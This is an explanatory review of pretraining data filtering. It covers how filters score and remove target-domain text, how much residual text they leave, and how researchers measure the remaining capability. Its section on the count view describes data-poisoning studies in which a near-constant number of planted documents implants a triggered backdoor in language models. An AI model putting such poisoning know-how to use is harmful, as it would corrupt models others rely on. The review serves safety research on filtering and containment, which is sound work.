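# Filter strictness and residual text in language-model pretraining

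## How a pretraining filter works and what it leaves behind

Pretraining data filtering removes text on a chosen subject from a language model's training data before training begins. The aim is to keep the model ignorant of that subject. A model that never read how to culture a dangerous virus, for example, should be little help to someone who wants to culture one. Every filter misses some text, usually a tiny share of the training data, but the data is so large that this can still be tens of thousands of documents.

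A language model predicts text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so worse predictions have a higher loss. For example, the loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The model's overall loss is the average over many positions.

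Pretraining is the first long stage of training, in which an optimiser repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) to reduce the loss. The text used is called the corpus, and it consists of documents, mostly web pages and articles. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a main corpus of 409,935,485 documents and about 500 billion tokens, or roughly 1,200 tokens per document, for models with 6.9 billion parameters.

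Researchers also use loss to measure knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measure a model's medical knowledge by its loss on medical papers it did not see in training. They reason that a model can hardly predict the next word of a clinical paper without having learned some medicine.

Many developers instead train on everything and suppress the unwanted knowledge afterwards, but further training can bring it back. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) lists several such "unlearning" methods that a few steps of further training undo. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues still had less biothreat knowledge than an unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering is effective against some unwanted capabilities but is limited by its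 cost, its errors and the damage it does to the quality of the corpus. Because of these errors, some unwanted text remains in the corpus after filtering.

### The steps of filtering

The target domain is the subject that a developer wants the model not to learn. The retained domain is everything the model should still learn as well as before.

Scoring comes first. Each document gets a number for how strongly it seems to belong to the target domain. The crudest scorer is a blocklist, a list of keywords, which counts how many of them a document contains. A learned classifier is a smaller model that the developer trains on labelled examples to do the scoring. (O'Brien and colleagues can chain the two, so that the classifier reads only the documents in which the blocklist finds at least two terms.)

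The developer then picks a threshold and removes every document that scores above it, so a lower threshold makes the filter stricter. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, chose a threshold of 0.939 for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105 for their classifier, but we can't tell from these two figures alone which filter was stricter. Researchers therefore tend to report strictness as the share of the corpus removed. Instead of setting a fixed threshold, Glarou and Jaggi rank documents by medical content and remove the highest-ranked ones until 20% of the tokens are gone.

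Some filters work on tokens instead of documents. Rathi and Radford's document classifier labelled 18% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, as medical, but they labelled only about half of the tokens in those documents as medical. Removing whole documents would also discard the other half. Their token filter keeps each document and drops the loss at the medical tokens, so the model reads them but isn't trained to predict them. A stricter version also replaces each medical token with a blank marker.

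Filtering shrinks the corpus, and a model that trains on less text tends to be worse at everything, so experimenters make up for the lost text. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered corpus from a larger pool, which let them match the unfiltered corpus example for example. O'Brien and colleagues had no larger pool, so they trained their filtered models on the remaining text slightly more than once, until the models had processed 550 billion tokens, as many as the unfiltered model. A second pass also repeats residual text, the target-domain text that stays in the corpus after filtering.

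The last step is to train two models from scratch, one on the filtered corpus and one on the unfiltered corpus. EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, explains in *Deep Ignorance*, its blog post introducing O'Brien and colleagues' models to general readers, that if the two models have the same size and training settings, any gap in knowledge comes from the data. Training from scratch also matters. Rathi and Radford's filter was about ten times less effective when they turned it on only after 40% of training.

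### Precision, recall and F1

A filter can remove text it should have kept and keep text it should have removed. Precision is the share of removed text that belongs to the target domain. Recall is the share of target-domain text that the filter removes. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents, of which 100 belong to the target domain, and a filter removes 223.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
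| On target | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Off target | 125 | 9,775 | 9,900 |
| Total | 223 | 9,777 | 10,000 |

Precision is 98 out of 223, or 44%. Recall is 98 out of 100, or 98%. The F1 score folds the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

which comes to 0.61. The counts are invented, but the rates are close to those that O'Brien and colleagues measured for their blocklist on the more varied of their two test sets.

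Residual text consists of false negatives, the target documents that a filter wrongly keeps. Precision doesn't measure these. F1 is not much better, because it gives a wrongly removed document the same weight as a wrongly kept one, which is a poor fit for anyone worried about weapons. Rathi and Radford set their threshold at the best F1 by default, as the fairest balance between the two errors, and test stricter settings separately. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) work directly with the "undiscovered" share of the target text, which is one minus recall.

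Recall is also harder to measure than precision. Reading a sample of what the filter removed is enough to estimate precision, but estimating recall requires knowing which target documents the filter kept, and nobody has a list of those. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, used a classifier to find harmful documents, in order to attach reflections to them rather than remove them, and then re-examined two samples of the documents it had flagged. Of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe, 2.7% really were. The audit covered only flagged documents, so it establishes that precision was low but leaves the number of missed documents unknown.

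A filter's accuracy is usually measured on documents with known labels, and the measurement is useful only if those documents resemble the real ones. Chen and colleagues used test documents written by language models. On these, a large model following written instructions reached an F1 of 0.96, and a small model trained for the task reached 0.94. When they added the large model as a second check on the small one, the combined filter failed. A model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on questions about weapons than an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones.

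### Counting what stays behind

With recall in hand, the number of documents that a filter leaves behind follows from one multiplication:

residual documents = corpus size × share on target × (1 − recall)

If 1% of a corpus of 400 million documents, about the size of O'Brien and colleagues', were on target, it would contain 4 million target documents. The 1% is a round number assumed for illustration. A filter with 98% recall would leave 80,000 of those documents in the corpus, and one with 99.9% recall would leave 4,000. Experimenters have taught models a behaviour with about 250 planted documents, and leaving only that many would require a recall of about 99.994%.

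Ordinary test sets are too small to confirm a recall of 99.994%. The larger of O'Brien and colleagues' test sets held about 10,800 on-target documents, of which the blocklist missed around 190. A filter with 99.994% recall would miss fewer than one on average. But a filter with 99.98% recall, which would leave 800 documents in the imagined corpus, would also have a fair chance of missing none, so a perfect result on that test would be weak evidence of the higher recall.

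At a given recall, the number of documents left behind is proportional to the subject's assumed share of the corpus. If 18% of the 400 million documents were about the filtered subject, as Rathi and Radford's classifier found for medicine in their educational corpus, a recall of 98% would leave 1.44 million. If the share were one document in ten thousand, the same recall would leave 800, and a recall of 99.4% would leave about 250. A filter for a rare subject can therefore have much lower recall than a filter for medicine and leave the same number of documents behind.

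A filter's precision also depends on the share of documents that are on target. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist removed 8.42% of their pretraining documents. If only 1% of the corpus was on target, fewer than one in eight of the removed documents could have been. By contrast, the blocklist's precision was 44% on the test set, where over a third of the documents were on target.

The formula counts documents, and that count can differ from the number of exposures, which are occurrences of a fact or pattern in the training text. In the corpus of *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, documents favoured for their quality appear two to seven times, and the classifier's score for one copy applies to all of them, so a single miss can mean seven exposures. The formula also covers only dedicated documents, those whose main subject is the target domain. The 1% therefore excludes passing mentions, which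 are sentences or phrases on the target domain inside documents about something else.

### Two doses and two ways to measure the response

Experiments on filtering vary either the filter's strictness or the number of exposures that remain. Rathi and Radford, for example, varied strictness by training models after removing anywhere from 3% to 50% of the tokens. To control the number of remaining exposures, an experimenter usually has to plant them, for example by seeding an otherwise ordinary corpus with a set number of documents that state an invented fact. Either variable can be treated as a dose, and plotting knowledge or behaviour against it gives a dose-response curve.

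Converting one curve into the other requires knowing the filter's recall, because a filter that removes 20% of a corpus may leave ten target documents or ten thousand. Planted documents are also made for the experiment, whereas residual text is whatever a filter missed, which is presumably less typical, and a model may not learn equally well from both.

Much of the work on hazardous subjects tests models with one set of questions, from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). These four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security are a harmless proxy for hazardous knowledge. They cover knowledge that is related to the dangerous material or underlies it, and leave out the sensitive details. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score does not prove that it is dangerous, since it may be unable to put the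 facts together.

Guessing alone gets a quarter of such questions right, so Chen and colleagues subtract it. Their chance-corrected score is

score = (accuracy of filtered model − chance) ÷ (accuracy of unfiltered model − chance)

A score of 1 means that the filter left accuracy unchanged, and 0 means that the filtered model is guessing. The filter lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the score is 5.8 ÷ 8.7, or 0.67, reported as a 33% drop. The raw drop is under three points, and each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points, so the score could range from about 0.59 to 0.75.

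The 25% chance floor is too low for some of these questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, and that three language models could all answer 405 of the 1,273 questions from the options alone. They therefore also report results on the other 868. To the extent that the filtered and unfiltered models both gain points from such shortcuts, the chance-corrected score understates how much knowledge the filter removed.

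Small models are a further difficulty, because they score near chance on multiple-choice questions even without a filter. Loss still separates them, but a difference in loss is hard to interpret by itself. Rathi and Radford turn it into compute, the amount of calculation that training takes. The compute slowdown is

slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on the target domain

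(Their appendix inverts the ratio.) To find the lower figure, they train unfiltered models of several sizes, plot loss against compute on logarithmic scales, and find where the unfiltered line reaches the filtered model's loss. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown on medical text was around 30 when they removed documents and over 7,000 when they blanked out tokens. An unfiltered model would therefore need less than one seven-thousandth of the token-filtered model's compute to predict medical text equally well.

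Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities because they could not afford to train models large enough to show them. The slowdown they measured on medical text does not necessarily carry over to text about weapons, let alone text about people or AI. Compute in their set-up grows roughly with the square of the parameter count, so if the unfiltered series covers the sizes they give, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, its smallest model used about 900 times less compute than its largest. A slowdown of 7,000 would then depend on extending the line beyond the models they trained.

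## Three views on how much residual text matters

Researchers who filter pretraining data expect some target text to survive, but they disagree about how much it matters. The graded view is that removing most of the text removes most of the capability, and that a stricter filter removes more of it. The count view is that models learn from so few examples that only the number of surviving documents matters, and that ordinary filters leave far too many. The containment view is that labels will always contain errors, so training has to confine whatever the filter misses. These views overlap. Rathi and Radford, who make the most detailed case for the graded view, also raise the worry behind the count view, and Shilov and colleagues use that worry to argue for containment.

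### The effect is graded

Rathi and Radford claim that a developer can make up for a weak classifier by lowering its threshold until it catches nearly all of the target text, and then training a large enough model on what is left. But when they flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, filtering became much less effective, and the first few errors did the most damage.

The argument is that even a weak classifier tends to score target text higher than other text, so as the threshold falls, the target text runs out first. For example, a very strict filter might remove 99.9% of the target text and 60% of everything else (the figures are invented), which would shrink the target text by a factor of 1,000 and the rest by a factor of only 2.5. Large models learn more from each token than small ones do, so a large model can recover its general abilities from the remaining 40%, but it has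 almost no text from which to learn the target domain.

Stricter filters made models worse at everything at the sizes that Rathi and Radford trained, and their argument is strongest only if the developer can keep adding compute.

O'Brien and colleagues also chose to remove too much, because they wanted few false negatives. Their stricter filter has no classifier and removes every document that the blocklist flags. They acknowledge that discarding so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect, but they expect better classifiers to remove less text unnecessarily, and call this "a tractable engineering problem". They also think filtering suits scientific knowledge in particular, because such knowledge is precise and comes from only a small subset of the training documents, so filtering out those documents removes its source.

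Chen and colleagues plot a model's score on questions about weapons against its scores on harmless subjects at a range of filter thresholds, so that a developer can pick the threshold that suits the product. In their tests, too strict a filter mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. They leave open how precisely a filter can separate harmful information from the general science around it.

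### What counts is the number of survivors

The count view draws on research into data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Nearly the same number worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data.

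The poisoning experiments were designed to study attacks, but supporters of the count view treat the result as evidence about learning in general, because the optimiser processes a planted document exactly as it does one that a filter missed. If a few hundred documents are enough to teach something, and that number doesn't grow with the corpus, then a developer has to get the number of survivors below it. The number of target documents does grow with the corpus, so the required recall rises too. The filter with 98% recall that left 80,000 documents in the earlier example would leave 1.6 million in a corpus 20 times as large. Its recall would have to reach 99.9% just to bring the number back to 80,000, which is still hundreds of times more than the poisoning experiments needed. Shilov and colleagues also conclude that larger models need increasingly accurate classifiers to keep the same level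 of protection.

One objection to the count view is that planted documents all teach the same thing, while residual text about virology covers thousands of different facts. A few hundred missed documents might expose a model to each fact only once, and the model would need many of those facts to be dangerous. Proponents of the count view reply that more capable models need fewer exposures.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could be "U-shaped". A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through the filter or from a few examples in its prompt. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters. Even if the trend reverses, they would expect filtering to be useful, because a model without the relevant knowledge would have to work through a dangerous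 task at length in its written reasoning. That would give the classifiers that monitor it much more text in which to detect the problem.

Kyle O'Brien led the filtering work in *Deep Ignorance*, one of the main papers in favour of filtering, but in a forum post in autumn 2026 he worried that the paper had been too optimistic. He argued that aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't hold up as models become more capable. His concern is that attackers can download an open-weight model and train it further on the missing subject, or supply the information in its prompt. Both attacks would work even if the filter had missed nothing, so his post supports the count view's pessimism about larger models but isn't evidence that surviving documents are the cause. He still thinks that filtering succeeds at preventing a model from learning a subject in pretraining.

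A more extreme possibility is that even a filter with perfect recall would not be enough, because dangerous capabilities could emerge from harmless text that the filter was right to keep. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether this can happen, how much of that text a model would need, and how the answer changes with scale.

### Labels will always contain errors

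Shilov and colleagues think that a better filter can't solve the problem. Accurate labels are too expensive for a whole corpus, so developers use cheap ones. Unwanted content often sits inside otherwise harmless documents. Many ideas also have both harmful and beneficial uses, so it isn't clear what the correct label would be. Developers who rely on filtering must either leave some dangerous text in or remove useful text. The alternative is to change what the model does with the text that the filter misses.

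They build on a method from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). Each training step uses a gradient, which indicates how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. Normally every parameter can change, but gradient routing blocks some of these changes so that text labelled as target-domain updates only a small part of the network that the developer has set aside. After training, the developer deletes that part, along with the knowledge stored there.

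Routing needs labels too, and Cloud and colleagues accept that using them to filter the data is the gold standard when the labels are complete. Routing has an advantage when they are incomplete. Once part of the network has specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to update the same part, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In one experiment they routed only the word "California" to a single internal dimension of a model, and words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension.

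Shilov and colleagues measure the difference as leakage. They train ordinary models on known amounts of target text to find how much an ordinary model would need to match the routed model's loss on the target domain. Leakage is that amount divided by the amount of target text that went unlabelled. A filter's leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns in full from everything the filter misses. Leakage for their version of gradient routing was far lower, and it fell as the models grew. They conclude that their method should become more useful with scale, whereas filtering would need better and better labels.

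They are cautious about how far their results extend. Their largest model had 254 million parameters, the method needs some extra compute, and they see it as one layer of protection among several. They also don't expect it to beat a perfect filter.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) later tested the idea under harder conditions, with labels removed from half of the training tokens. The filtering baseline had to treat all the unlabelled text as safe, while the routed model let it update every part of the network. The routed model kept an advantage, and the researchers suspect that absorption was the reason.

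Random errors may also be easier to absorb than those of a real classifier, which can consistently miss a whole type of document. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) addresses this by using monitors with systematic blind spots, and it applies gradient routing to larger models than earlier work did. But its experiments start from a pretrained model, so they don't show whether routing would contain the systematic errors of a pretraining filter.

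### Where the views part

On the graded view, each step towards a stricter filter reduces the capability further but also does some harm to other capabilities. On the count view, raising recall from 98% to 99% halves the number of documents that get through, but this achieves little if the remaining half is still more than enough to teach the capability. The capability would then barely change until very few documents were left, and drop steeply after that. Rathi and Radford's evidence partly supports both views. The first labelling errors did the most damage, as the count view would predict, but stricter thresholds still helped, as the graded view would predict. Supporters of containment expect that tightening the filter will do too much harm to the retained domain before it solves the problem.

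**Count or share.** A filter with fixed recall can protect models of any size if the share of target text in the corpus is what matters, because adding clean text dilutes what the filter misses, but not if the count matters. The backdoor experiments support the count view. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the density of poisoned documents within each training batch made little difference, although further training on clean data weakened the backdoors somewhat. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) instead expresses the amount of poison as a share of the training tokens, and its results indicate that a model's sensitivity depends on how far training has progressed as well as on model size. One of its measures is how much poison worsens predictions of clean text, which differs from learning a fact or a hidden behaviour.

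Recall usually counts whole documents, which would be misleading if models learn a lot from passing mentions in other documents. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as a reason to filter tokens. It picked up some basic French from English documents that occasionally contained a few words of French. O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist that keeps any document with only one listed term, yet their filtered models scored around chance on some tests of biothreat knowledge. Passing mentions were evidently not enough to restore that knowledge in models of 6.9 billion parameters.

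Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models get larger, while Shilov and colleagues infer that larger models need more accurate filters. Both could be right, because the two claims rest on different comparisons. The compute slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one. A large filtered model can be further behind its unfiltered counterpart than a small one is, and still know more about the target domain than the small filtered model does. For someone worried about misuse, the comparison between the two filtered models is the important one.

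The main filtering experiments behind these views targeted medicine, weapons-related science and general biology, and none filtered text about people or AI. Rathi and Radford nevertheless hypothesise that their results extend to text that might make a model misaligned, such as stories about misbehaving AI or descriptions of how researchers monitor models. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe how an AI could deceive people or sabotage their work, in the hope that models would be less able and less inclined to do so.

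Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate with adversarial prompts, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge but not on propensities. A model doesn't need precise knowledge to show propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes filtering as more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. Text about AI could give a model both facts and propensities. If the distinction holds, the studies in medicine and biology may be a reasonable guide to the facts, but the backdoor experiments, which planted behaviours, could be the closer guide to the propensities.

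## What changes as a classifier's threshold is tightened

The case for the graded view rests largely on experiments by Rathi and Radford, who trained many models on the same corpus and varied how much of it the filter removed. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects, so the results apply to weapons, people or AI only by analogy.

Biology was the most important retained domain to measure because it is close to medicine, so an imprecise filter damages it first. Rathi and Radford counted virology, immunology, human physiology and neurology as medicine, but not public health, epidemiology or psychiatry. They based this boundary mostly on the topics in the medical exams that they later used as tests, which a developer worried about an unfamiliar hazard could not do. They trained on FineWeb-Edu because even their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, did poorly on the medical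 tests after training on ordinary web text.

### Labelling medical tokens

The labels came from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a language model's internal activity as a few active features out of many thousands. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable kind of text, so another language model can write a short description of it. Rathi and Radford used the features of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and kept about 600 with reliable medical descriptions. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly, or if one responded at all and the token next to it was already labelled medical. The second rule can spread the label from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter".

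Running a model of that size over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so they labelled a sample of 128,000 documents and used it to train a probe, a linear classifier that takes another model's internal values as input. The probe used two small language models, one processing text from left to right and the other from right to left, because a word like "virus" can be a medical or a computer security term, depending on the words on either side. Its F1 on educational web pages was 0.894, against 0.812 for a probe on a larger general-purpose model. These scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which are noisy, and the best probe disagreed with those labels on 11% of tokens.

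Document removal uses a probe that scores whole documents, while loss masking and token removal use a separate token probe. Loss masking, the milder of the two token filters, keeps medical tokens as context for the words that follow, so the model may learn something about their meaning. Token removal blanks them out, which prevents this but leaves gaps in the surrounding sentences.

### Removing between 3% and 50% of the tokens

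For the main sweep, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models on data filtered by document or by token, at thresholds that removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens. They plotted each model's loss on medical papers against its loss on biology papers. A good filter produces a model with high medical loss and low biology loss.

Glarou and Jaggi, who rebuilt the token probe for their own study of medicine, found that the threshold with the best F1 hides 9.2% of tokens. If about that share of the corpus is medical, the filter at the loose end of the sweep, which removes 3% of tokens, must leave at least two thirds of the medical tokens in place, even if everything it removes is medical. The filter at the strict end, which removes 50%, can catch nearly all of the medical tokens, but more than four fifths of what it removes must be non-medical.

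Throughout the sweep, token filtering reached the same medical loss as document filtering with a lower loss on biology, because many documents contain a small amount of medical text. According to the classifier, about 23% of documents had no medical tokens, 40% had some but no more than a tenth, and 37% were more than one tenth medical. An article on hydroponic farming, for example, mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. A token filter can remove that sentence and keep the rest of the article, whereas a document filter has to keep the sentence or discard the whole article. As a document filter tightens, it discards more text with little medicine in it, some of which is biology.

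Some of the 40% are probably classifier errors. One wrongly flagged token is enough for a document to count as partly medical, and a probe that is wrong on about one token in ten will wrongly flag many long documents. Such errors can also affect the 37% figure, but less.

Loss is a slightly unfair measure here because masking acts directly on the loss of medical tokens, so Rathi and Radford also tested their 1.8-billion-parameter models on questions, with each filter set to its best F1. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored near chance. On one of these, and on a broader set of medical questions, the token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one, and they matched it on the subjects that both were supposed to keep. The difference is clearer in the models' written answers. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly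 answered contaminated food. The document-filtered model also gave food as the cause, but named the wrong bacteria. The model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as the causes.

Document filtering also made the models harder to steer. Rathi and Radford trained each model to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. After token removal, the model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused both kinds at nearly the same rate. They suspect that a model never trained on medical tokens can easily recognise them as unfamiliar. Earlier toxicity filters produced the opposite result, perhaps because toxic remarks consist of ordinary words.

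Glarou and Jaggi offer a partial check on the comparison. They removed documents making up 20% of the tokens, and trained other models with a token filter that hid 15% of tokens, or 20% at the largest size. At 521 million parameters, the loss on correct answers to medical questions rose by 1.37 with the document filter and by 2.61 with the token filter. On biology questions it rose by 0.40 and 0.72. The token filter therefore did about twice as much damage in both subjects. The ratio of biology damage to medical damage was almost the same for both filters at each of their four model sizes. This doesn't contradict the sweep, which compared filters at equal medical loss. A document filter tightened until the medical loss rose by 2.61 might well have raised the biology loss by more than 0.72, but they tested only one setting for each filter, so their results can't show that.

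They also measured how many tokens of medical fine-tuning an attacker needs to return a filtered model to the unfiltered model's loss. At about one billion parameters, the attacker needed 2.16 times as many tokens after token filtering as after document filtering. Rathi and Radford's figures for 1.8 billion parameters imply a factor of nearly nine. The two studies differed in model size, optimiser and document classifier, and any of these could account for the gap.

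### What a threshold does to recall

Glarou and Jaggi report recall as well as the share removed for their document classifier, which they tested on randomly sampled pages from FineWeb-Edu:

| Share of tokens removed | Precision | Recall | Medical documents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | 51% | 49% |
| about 11% (best F1) | about 72% | 85% | 15% |
| 20% | 45% | 99% | 1% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the others, assuming that the removed documents are of average length. An F1 of 0.78 and a recall of 85% imply a precision of about 72%. On the same assumption, the first and last rows both imply that about 9% of the corpus is medical.

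The strictest filter, the 20% cut, leaves one medical document in a hundred and removes only about 12% of the non-medical text. This is an example of the asymmetry that the graded view relies on. F1 barely reflects it. The 5% cut scores 0.66 and the 20% cut scores 0.62, so the looser filter appears slightly better, although it leaves about fifty times as many medical documents.

The 99% recall is measured against labels from a language model, which had an F1 of 0.89 on 300 documents that Glarou and Jaggi labelled by hand. If the language model and the classifier miss the same kind of document, the true recall is lower. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that such blind spots could also affect their evaluation text, because they used the classifier to sort it.

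Removing the same share of a corpus also doesn't mean the same strictness in every study, because estimates of how much of the text is medical differ. The implied estimate of 9% is half of the 18% of documents that Rathi and Radford's classifier labelled as medical, even though both groups used nearly the same definition on the same corpus. In *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*, Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025) scored pages for their value as medical training text, and 28% of the corpus passed their cut. A filter that removes 20% of FineWeb-Edu therefore removes more than twice the medical share on the 9% estimate, but too little to cover it on the 28% estimate.

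### What the last few points of accuracy are worth

To find out how much classifier errors matter, Rathi and Radford took the labels from their best token probe and flipped a random share of them, so that some medical tokens became non-medical and vice versa. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each noise level and computed the compute slowdown on medical text. With a classifier accuracy *a* and a flip rate *r*, the resulting error rate is

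error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

When *a* is 0.89, the error rate is 11% with no labels flipped, about 15% with 5% flipped, and about 27% with 20% flipped.

The slowdown fell as a power law in the error rate, dropping steeply when errors were rare and levelling off as they became common. Some of the levelling is inevitable because at an error rate of 50% the labels carry no information and medical and other text are removed in equal proportion, so the filter can't get much worse from there.

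A power law has the form slowdown = c × (error rate)^−k, where c and k are constants, so halving the error rate always multiplies the slowdown by 2^k. If k were 2, a value chosen only for illustration, going from 22% errors to 11% would quadruple the slowdown, and so would going from 11% to 5.5%. A one-point improvement has a larger effect when the error rate is already low. Going from 11% to 10% would raise the slowdown by about a fifth, while going from 2% to 1% would quadruple it. If the power law holds, a developer who stops at a good classifier because further improvements look small gives up most of the benefit.

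That conclusion is uncertain because the experiment could only make the labels worse, so it has no data below an error rate of 11%, where the last few points lie. The power law can't hold down to zero errors, because it would predict an infinite slowdown there, and a model that has read no medicine can still predict much of a medical paper from its grammar and ordinary vocabulary. Some of the 11% are mistakes in the autoencoder's labels, and a probe that learned to copy those would not be a better filter.

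Random flips also leave a little text on every medical topic, which probably lowers a model's average loss across medicine more than the systematic errors of a real classifier do. Systematic errors could leave a model competent in the one topic that mattered while barely changing its average loss.

Real classifiers provide better evidence that accuracy matters. Rathi and Radford filtered the corpus with each of the probes they had built, whose F1 on web pages ranged from 0.812 to 0.894, and set every threshold to remove exactly 20% of tokens. The more accurate probes made better filters, and since all of them removed the same amount of text, the improvement came from which text they removed.

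### Making up for a weak classifier

Rathi and Radford tested whether a lower, stricter threshold can make up for a weak classifier. They used loss masking at increasingly strict thresholds to train series of models of up to 521 million parameters. With stricter filters, the models came closer to the ideal of high loss on medical text and low loss elsewhere as they grew.

This experiment used the best of the paper's classifiers, though. Lowering a good probe's threshold makes it imprecise, but it still ranks tokens well, so medical tokens are removed first. A weak probe ranks tokens poorly and has to remove much more non-medical text to reach the same recall. The comparison at a fixed 20% cut shows that ranking quality still matters at a strict setting. The claim about weak classifiers is therefore a plausible extrapolation. Testing it would require tightening a weak probe until it matched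 a strong one on medical loss, then comparing the damage outside medicine.

The stricter filters also raised the loss on retained text. With loss masking, some of this increase is expected because the model learns from fewer tokens with the same compute. A model that masks half of its tokens still processes all of them, so it needs twice the compute to learn from as many tokens as an unfiltered model.

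How much a document filter harms a model's general ability depends on whether there is more text to replace what it removes. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, models trained without the most medical 20% of the corpus had a loss on general text 0.02 to 0.03 lower than unfiltered models. Both were trained for the same number of steps, so general text took the place of the medical text. Their token filter raised general loss by 0.02 to 0.06. The largest of these models needed only about 20 billion tokens, a small fraction of FineWeb-Edu. A developer who already uses all the available text would have to repeat some of it, as O'Brien and colleagues did. General loss was also measured only on documents that had passed the filter, so it would not reflect the loss of knowledge found mainly in documents the filter removed by mistake.

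Developers already discard much more than 20% of their raw text for other reasons. One quality-filtering stage examined in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) leaves 13% of the data. But quality filters are meant to discard text that models learn little from, while an overly strict subject filter discards good text about neighbouring subjects, which is harder to replace.

### Cheaper labels

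Medicine is easy to label because language models already know a lot about it. In other domains, a developer might have only labels for whole documents or labels from a weak model, and Rathi and Radford tried both kinds.

In the first test, a language model labelled entire sentences or documents as medical, and each token took the label of the sentence or document containing it. Token probes trained on these coarse labels were only slightly worse than those trained on individual token labels. The resulting filters were also only slightly worse, although the gap widened as the models grew. In the second test, a probe on a 13-million-parameter model labelled the training data for a probe on a much larger model. With token probes, the larger model's probe outperformed the smaller model's, but with document probes it was consistently worse.

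One likely reason is that a token probe sees millions of examples, so scattered errors in their labels tend to cancel out, while a document probe gets one label per document. The result matters for a strict threshold because a probe that corrects some of its teacher's errors can reach high recall before it starts removing text from the retained domain. It would matter most for a subject catalogued less thoroughly than medicine. But both tests used medicine, and a weak labeller of a vaguer subject could make errors that don't cancel.

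### Other curves

Ostapenko and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, adding medical text and measuring what a model gained. They took a 7-billion-parameter model late in its training and continued it with extra medical text as 10% of the mixture, in amounts from about 210 million to 7.5 billion tokens. On medical questions, the gain over a model that continued on the ordinary mixture roughly followed a power law, the same form as the label-noise curve. But this result comes from the high end of the scale, because the full model already answered about 56% of medical questions correctly, and the smallest amount of added text was more than many filters would leave behind.

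*No Safe Dose* (2026) varied the share of unsafe images in the training data of image generators. At both model sizes tested, 16% to 17% of generated images were unsafe when the training data contained no unsafe images, and about 20% were unsafe when it contained 1.2%. Even a perfect filter would therefore have lowered the rate by only about four points. Nudity and sexual content responded strongly to the unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm, which depend more on context, barely did. These results concern images and behaviour, and may not carry over to factual knowledge in text, but they show that factors other than residual examples can limit what a stricter filter achieves.

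The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports a smaller effect of stricter filtering on language models' behaviours. The experimenters filtered fine-tuning data, the smaller set of examples that developers use after pretraining. They ranked 25,000 documents by estimated influence on a behaviour, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For every behaviour except refusal, removing the top 10% worked no better than removing a random 10%. Removing the top 25% did little more. The behaviours may have come from too many documents for a modest cut to remove them all, or the influence estimates may have been poor.

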